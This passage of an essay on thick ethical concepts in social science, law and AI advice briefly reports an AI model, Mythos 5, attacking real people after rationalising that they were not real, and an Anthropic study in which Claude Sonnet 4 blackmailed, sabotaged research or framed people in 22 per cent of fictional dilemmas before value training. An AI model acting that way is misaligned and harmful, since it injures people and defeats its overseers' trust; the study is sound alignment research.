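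Supporters of this reading have to say what was missing without pointing only to the bad conduct. If acting badly is enough to show that someone didn't really know, no experiment could count against the claim. They could look for independent signs, such as mistakes about unfamiliar cases or answers that change when the question comes up in the middle of a task. Mythos 5 showed one such sign when it said that an attack would harm real people and then, while attacking, concluded that the people weren't real. But that inconsistency was about whether the targets were real, and it doesn't suggest that the model misunderstood what harm is or why people object to it.

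For simple verdicts of right and wrong, the first reading is better supported. Psychopathy makes little difference to people's answers, and the model could say what was wrong with the attack. The second reading remains a serious possibility for thick concepts, because the two studies of people that came closest to testing such concepts both found differences. Neither study established whether the participants misunderstood the concepts or merely rejected other people's standards.

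Models also differ from people in a way that neither reading allows for. When Tom says that it would be kind to help and then stays in his seat, we assume that the same person who knew what was kind failed to do it. A model may have learned to answer questions about harm from one part of its training and to complete long tasks from another, with little connection between them. The question of whether Mythos 5 "really knew" that the attack was wrong may then have no single answer, because it could have had knowledge that it could use in conversation but that had little influence on its work.

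## Whether good advice and social research need thick concepts

An outsider can predict what the villagers will call lewd by knowing only what they object to. A sociologist asking whether the villagers live well also has to decide which standards to apply, and so does an adviser when Owen asks what to do next.

### Value freedom and its critics

In essays published between 1904 and 1919, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that social science should be value-free. He accepted that scholars' values determine which questions seem worth asking, and that much social research consists of finding out what people value. But he thought evidence could never establish which ends people ought to pursue. Scholars could say what people would have to give up for a policy and whether its supporters' aims were consistent, but they should keep their own verdicts out of their findings. He thought even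 an anarchist could be a good legal scholar, and might notice assumptions that believers in the law took for granted. On this view, social researchers can do their work without sharing the evaluations they often need to track.

The political philosopher Leo Strauss objected in 1953 that Weber's rule would let a historian describe everything the guards did in a concentration camp but not call it cruel. Readers would see the cruelty anyway, so leaving out the word would only make the report roundabout, as in the plain account of the depot.

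In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel defended value freedom by distinguishing two kinds of judgment. A characterising judgment is an estimate of how far something fits a recognised type, while an appraising judgment expresses approval or disapproval of it. A physiologist can establish that an animal is anaemic by examining its blood, and whether anaemia is bad is a separate question. Nagel thought that social scientists could separate the two kinds of judgment in the same way, even though their words often combine them. On his view, a historian could call the guards cruel to characterise them without also appraising them.

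Putnam replied that a historian can't characterise people as cruel without taking up an evaluative point of view, because the description and the evaluation are entangled. He made the same point about economics. Amartya Sen assesses development by what people can do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of their community. Putnam observed that almost all the vocabulary of this approach is evaluative and descriptive at once.

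Nagel's distinction still works if historians say whose standards they are using. "Cruel by the standards of the time" characterises an act without approving or disapproving of it, although applying those standards to a new case may require understanding their point. The distinction is harder to apply when researchers have to choose between standards. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a hypothesis about an empirical relation a "mixed claim" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment, as in "Long commutes reduce well-being." Researchers can test this claim empirically only after deciding whether well-being means pleasure, life satisfaction or something else, and that decision depends on what they think is good for people.

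Alexandrova thinks the main dangers of such research are that researchers will impose their values on people who reject those values, or will rely on values without noticing. She doesn't conclude that the research is mere opinion. She recommends that researchers identify the value judgments in their measures, check whether the results depend on disputed ones, and consult the people affected.

### What a neutral measure of intelligence measures

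Researchers could try to avoid mixed claims by replacing the thick concept with a technical term. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) discusses an attempt to do this with intelligence, which the paper regards as a thick concept because the word both describes people's abilities and praises them. People disagree, within and between cultures, about which abilities the word covers. The psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham therefore proposed studying Spearman's *g*, a statistical factor that represents what people's scores on different mental tasks have in common.

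Suppose a psychologist gives the drivers at the depot three written tests, on arithmetic, route planning and spotting bad arguments. Scores on arithmetic and routes have a correlation of 0.72, arithmetic and arguments 0.63, and routes and arguments 0.56. If a single hidden factor explains all three correlations, each one equals the product of the two tests' own correlations with the factor. The square of the arithmetic test's correlation with the factor is then

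0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

so the correlation itself is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for routes and 0.7 for arguments. The psychologist has found a common factor without any opinion about what makes a driver clever.

But Owen and any other drivers who read badly will have done badly on all three tests, however well they can plan a route. The factor might be mostly reading skill. If the psychologist read the questions aloud, the correlations might produce a different factor. The psychologist can't tell from the arithmetic which factor is closer to intelligence. Preferring the spoken tests requires some idea of what intelligence is and why bad reading shouldn't count against it.

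Professional tests avoid this mistake by including tasks such as solving visual puzzles and repeating a list of spoken digits. Somebody still had to choose those tasks and leave out others, such as calming an angry customer. According to Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, researchers have long worried that the nature of *g* may vary with the set of tasks, and *g* accounts for at most about half of the variation in IQ scores.

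The neutral substitute, *g*, measures whatever helps people do well across the chosen tasks, which may be very useful for predicting exam results. But if parents ask whether a school makes children more intelligent, a researcher who answers that it raises their *g* avoids the value judgment by answering a slightly different question. The parents still have to decide whether *g* is the kind of intelligence they care about.

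### Why courts keep the word "reasonable"

Courts have also tried to replace an evaluative standard with a more definite rule. In 1927, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the US Supreme Court wrote that a driver at a railway crossing who couldn't otherwise be sure that no train was coming had to stop, get out and look. Seven years later, the court heard the case of John Pokora. Parked railway wagons had blocked his view of the line, so he stopped his truck and listened. He heard nothing and drove on, and a train hit him. Under Holmes's rule, he had been careless. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out might have been useless or even dangerous, because a train could arrive while the driver was walking back to his truck. The court limited the rule and left it to a jury to decide whether Pokora had been reasonably cautious.

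The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why lawmakers use such standards. They want people to take precautions against serious harm without sacrificing too much of other interests that deserve respect. They can't foresee every combination of danger and sacrifice that will arise, so they leave courts to weigh them case by case. Courts can use Learned Hand's formula to organise this weighing but, as the example of the speeding driver showed, it doesn't determine which interests deserve respect.

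A jury still can't interpret "reasonable" however it likes. Lawyers can compare a new case with earlier ones, judges give reasons for their rulings, and higher courts can correct them. These practices make the standard more predictable without turning it into a formula. Where many similar cases arise and certainty matters more than a perfect fit, lawmakers often prefer a number, as with speed limits.

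### An adviser who knows outcomes and preferences

Suppose Owen's employer offers him £3,000 and a transfer to another depot if he promises never to mention that Monday morning again. He asks an adviser who knows only his preferences and the likely outcomes. The money would clear his debts, most people who accept such offers are still in work a year later, and Owen would rather not see the other drivers again. The adviser tells him to accept.

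That may be the right choice. But the adviser hasn't noticed that the company is paying for Owen's silence and hasn't offered to make amends. The adviser also hasn't noticed that Owen may want to avoid the other drivers because he is ashamed, although he did nothing shameful. A good friend would probably tell him that before discussing the money. The friend would help Owen see what he was choosing between, as the adviser in Williams's example does by recognising a betrayal.

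*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of systems that represent people's values by ranking their preferences. If someone puts a career before relationships, the ranking is the same whether the reason is ambition or pressure from other people. *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) also objects to making the fulfilment of preferences the aim of an ethics for AI.

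A defender of preferences could give the adviser more information, such as what Owen would prefer if he were calm and well informed, or whether he is likely to regret the deal. This would help, because Owen should know if most people in his position later regret signing. But Edelman and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide what counts as well informed and which conditions make a preference unreliable. An adviser who discounts preferences that come from undeserved shame is already using a thick concept, while one who doesn't gives Owen's wish to hide as much weight as his wish to pay his debts.

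### Values or their proxies

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that AI designers routinely make this kind of mistake. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Chang said in a February 2025 talk that designers wrongly assume they can achieve an evaluative aim by pursuing a non-evaluative proxy across a wide range of circumstances. For example, a company that wants the best candidate for a job might build a system that looks for CVs like those of its existing staff. The system may reject good candidates because they belong to a different demographic group. Chang proposes that machines mostly process evaluative facts directly, and that each be a small system for one kind of evaluative problem.

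A well-known case both supports and complicates this proposal. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care by predicting how much each patient's treatment would cost. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program underestimated how much help Black patients needed. This is the sort of failure Chang describes. But the researchers greatly reduced the bias by using a better proxy, which combined predictions of health and cost. They could tell that it was better because they understood that the program was meant to find patients in need.

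Chang's alternative also depends on where the evaluative facts come from. If a hiring system takes as input that a candidate is "reliable", some person or program has already made that judgment. A manager who thinks mothers are unreliable could pass that prejudice on to the system. Processing values directly avoids one kind of error, but the system still needs a trustworthy source of evaluations.

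Chang's second objection concerns hard choices. Chang's *Human in the Loop!* gives the example of choosing between careers in law and graphic design. A career app could show what percentage of similar people succeeded in each, but the choice might still be hard, because each career is better in some ways and neither is better overall. Chang says the two are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. If they were equal, it would be fine to toss a coin. In a hard choice, Chang thinks, a person can instead commit to one option and thereby make it the better one for them. A machine might predict the commitment but couldn't make it on the person's behalf. *The Parity Model*, from the Oxford Faculty of Law, describes a publicly funded project, led by Chang, to design systems that recognise such choices.

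If Chang is right, an adviser who could perfectly predict which career someone would choose should still sometimes leave the choice to that person. This limit applies to any adviser, including one fluent in thick concepts.

### Promoting honesty honestly

Peli Grietzer's more radical objection to preferences and goals, in The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, is that rational people don't direct their actions at final goals at all. They follow practices, such as mathematics or friendship, which include their own standards for judging what people do within them. A good mathematician tries to advance mathematics by doing excellent mathematics, not by bribing journal editors. Grietzer summarizes this as "promote x x-ingly".

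He treats kindness and honesty as practices too, although they apply to everything a person does. He also suggests how an artificial agent might follow them. The agent gives each possible action one score for how honest it is and another for how much honesty it is expected to lead to later. Both scores have an upper limit, and the limit for future honesty is lower. Suppose the limits are 10 and 4, and the manager of a depot wants the drivers to be more honest about accidents.

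| What the manager could do | Honesty of the act | Future honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a complete account of the manager's own recent accident | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Give a slightly less complete account, and use the time to set up a way to report mistakes without punishment | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Fake an accident to catch drivers who lie | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The manager accepts a small loss of candour now for a large gain later, but never sets the trap, because the trap's total could not exceed 5, however many lies it prevented. An agent that simply maximised honesty over time might set the trap.

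Grietzer's account requires that honest acts are in fact usually an effective way to produce more honesty. This is plausible for people who deal with one another repeatedly, but less plausible for someone surrounded by swindlers. The account also still needs thick concepts, because something has to score the acts. Grietzer expects a language model to do this in training, and human experts to judge whether later versions have captured the concept better.

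Having its own standards doesn't make a practice good, either. Duellists promoted honour by acting honourably, and Grietzer admits that harmful patterns can also sustain themselves. He imagines an AI marriage counsellor on Mars that looks after a couple very well while stripping the Earth for computing power. To rule this out, he requires every practice to be carried out kindly, respectfully and honestly. These are thick concepts, and without them a specialised practice could be used to justify anything done in its name.

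### Two meanings of "thick"

Edelman and colleagues call their proposal "thick models of value". They take the word "thick" from both the philosophical distinction between thick and thin concepts and Geertz's thick description, so they don't simply mean models that use thick concepts. In their sense, a model of value is thick if it has a definite structure that separates values from passing tastes and pressures, represents shared norms, and shows why people hold a value so that it can guide new decisions.

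Either meaning of "thick" can apply without the other. A list of instructions such as "be kind" and "be fair" contains thick concepts, but Edelman and colleagues would call it "values-as-text" because it doesn't specify how the instructions relate to one another or what counts as following them. A model could also be thick in their sense while using mostly thin concepts, if it recorded that one outcome was better than another, for whom, and why.

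Edelman and colleagues illustrate the weakness of plain text with a student who asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to be helpful might support giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers. They think a system without further structure will resolve such questions inconsistently.

In one of Edelman and colleagues' examples of a better method, participants were asked how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. They said what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, such as what would be supportive or compassionate, rather than giving slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice". Their answers may reveal agreement that the slogans hide, although people who agree on "compassionate" can still disagree about what compassion requires here. Edelman and colleagues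 acknowledge that thick models of value are still mostly theoretical.

### A constitution in ordinary ethical language

Anthropic took a different approach in January 2026 with *Claude's Constitution*, which describes in ordinary language the values its Claude models are meant to have and which the company uses in training. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgment to strict rules and explain the rules they do include. They care less about whether a model can theorise about ethics than about whether it can act ethically in a particular situation. An article in Lawfare read the document as Aristotelian virtue ethics.

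The document relies heavily on thick concepts. It calls for honesty that is tactful and caring, and it warns against "epistemic cowardice", which means giving vague answers to avoid controversy. It also describes in detail what honesty involves. For example, a model should not create a false impression through selective emphasis, even if every sentence is true. If someone's pet has died of an illness that a vet might have caught, the model shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time.

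This document partly answers Edelman and colleagues' earlier criticism of values-as-text, because it explains the relations between many of its values and what to do when some of them conflict. But a model still has to interpret the text, and nobody can check in advance that it will do so consistently.

The document also allows the disengaged use of concepts. A model may explain what a tarot card means if the context makes clear that it isn't endorsing tarot. It could presumably explain in the same way why the villagers would call a dance lewd. On political subjects, the document asks the model to use neutral terms where possible and generally not to volunteer its opinions. So although the document is full of thick concepts, it recommends avoiding some of them when advising people who disagree about the values those concepts convey.

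### When the thick word is the problem

Suppose Owen complains to a newspaper about his company, and the company asks an adviser whether this was disloyal. The word "disloyal" suggests that Owen owed the company his silence. An adviser who discusses only how disloyal he was accepts that suggestion without examining it. The adviser would do better to ask whether Owen had promised to keep quiet, whom the complaint harmed, and whether he did anything wrong. "Wrong" is a thin word, so using it doesn't assume that he owed the company anything.

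Words like "unladylike" can also make a local prejudice sound like an observation, and an adviser who talks to millions of people could spread such prejudices widely.

Explicit principles are easier to inspect. If a company's rule is that staff may report any mistreatment to anyone, an employee can see what it permits and argue for changing it. Askell and colleagues accept that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and don't depend on the good sense of the people following them. They therefore give their AI models a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one against giving serious help to people trying to build weapons capable of mass casualties. They also want the models not to undermine human oversight, partly because training may have given a model bad values without anyone noticing.

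This argument strongly supports stating principles in thin terms when people need to challenge a decision, and using fixed rules when mistakes would be disastrous, but it less strongly supports doing without thick concepts altogether. The rule about reporting mistreatment contains a thick concept, and to apply a principle such as "do not cause unjustified harm", someone must still notice that asking Owen to read aloud was harmful. An adviser who thought of what Carol did as humiliating would be more likely to notice the harm, and could then set out the details so that others could dispute the judgment.

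### Teaching reasons and teaching examples

If good conduct depends on understanding why some acts are cruel or dishonest, training a model on ethical reasons should work better in new situations than training it on correct behaviour alone. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested a similar prediction at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22 per cent of tests.

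They then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples. In some, an AI faced a similar dilemma and behaved well. In others, it behaved equally well and also reasoned about its values. In a third kind, a user asked for advice about an ethical problem that the AI did not face itself. The user received a thoughtful answer, which had been rewritten in a separate step to fit Anthropic's constitution.

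| Additional training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |
| Advice to users, with the final rewriting | about 1% |

The advice worked so well with only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas. The model trained on it also did better on a broader set of tests. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in its training.

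The results support the view that reasons generalise better than examples alone, but the comparison didn't isolate the effect of reasons. Kutasov and colleagues produced the examples with better reasoning by giving the model extra instructions, which they removed before training. In the most effective version, they also instructed the model to follow established rules, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The model may have learned those attitudes from the examples, as well as the reasons for them. Similarly, rewriting the advice could have improved its conclusions as well as its explanations.

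The experiment also did not compare thick concepts with thin ones. In a sample response after the advice training, the model rejected blackmail as "manipulative" and a "betrayal of basic ethical principles". To test whether such words mattered, the researchers could train another copy of the model on the same advice, replacing each thick word with a neutral description and the verdict "wrong". If that copy did just as well in unfamiliar situations, the explanations would have worked without thick concepts.

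Learning to advise other people changed what the model did itself, even though the Mythos 5 incident suggested that a model's answers about harm might have little influence on its work. But this carry-over has limits. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, then asked them both what Claude believes and what "you" believe. The answers differed, even in Claude Opus 4.5. The models had learned to describe Claude's values more fully than to give them as their own.
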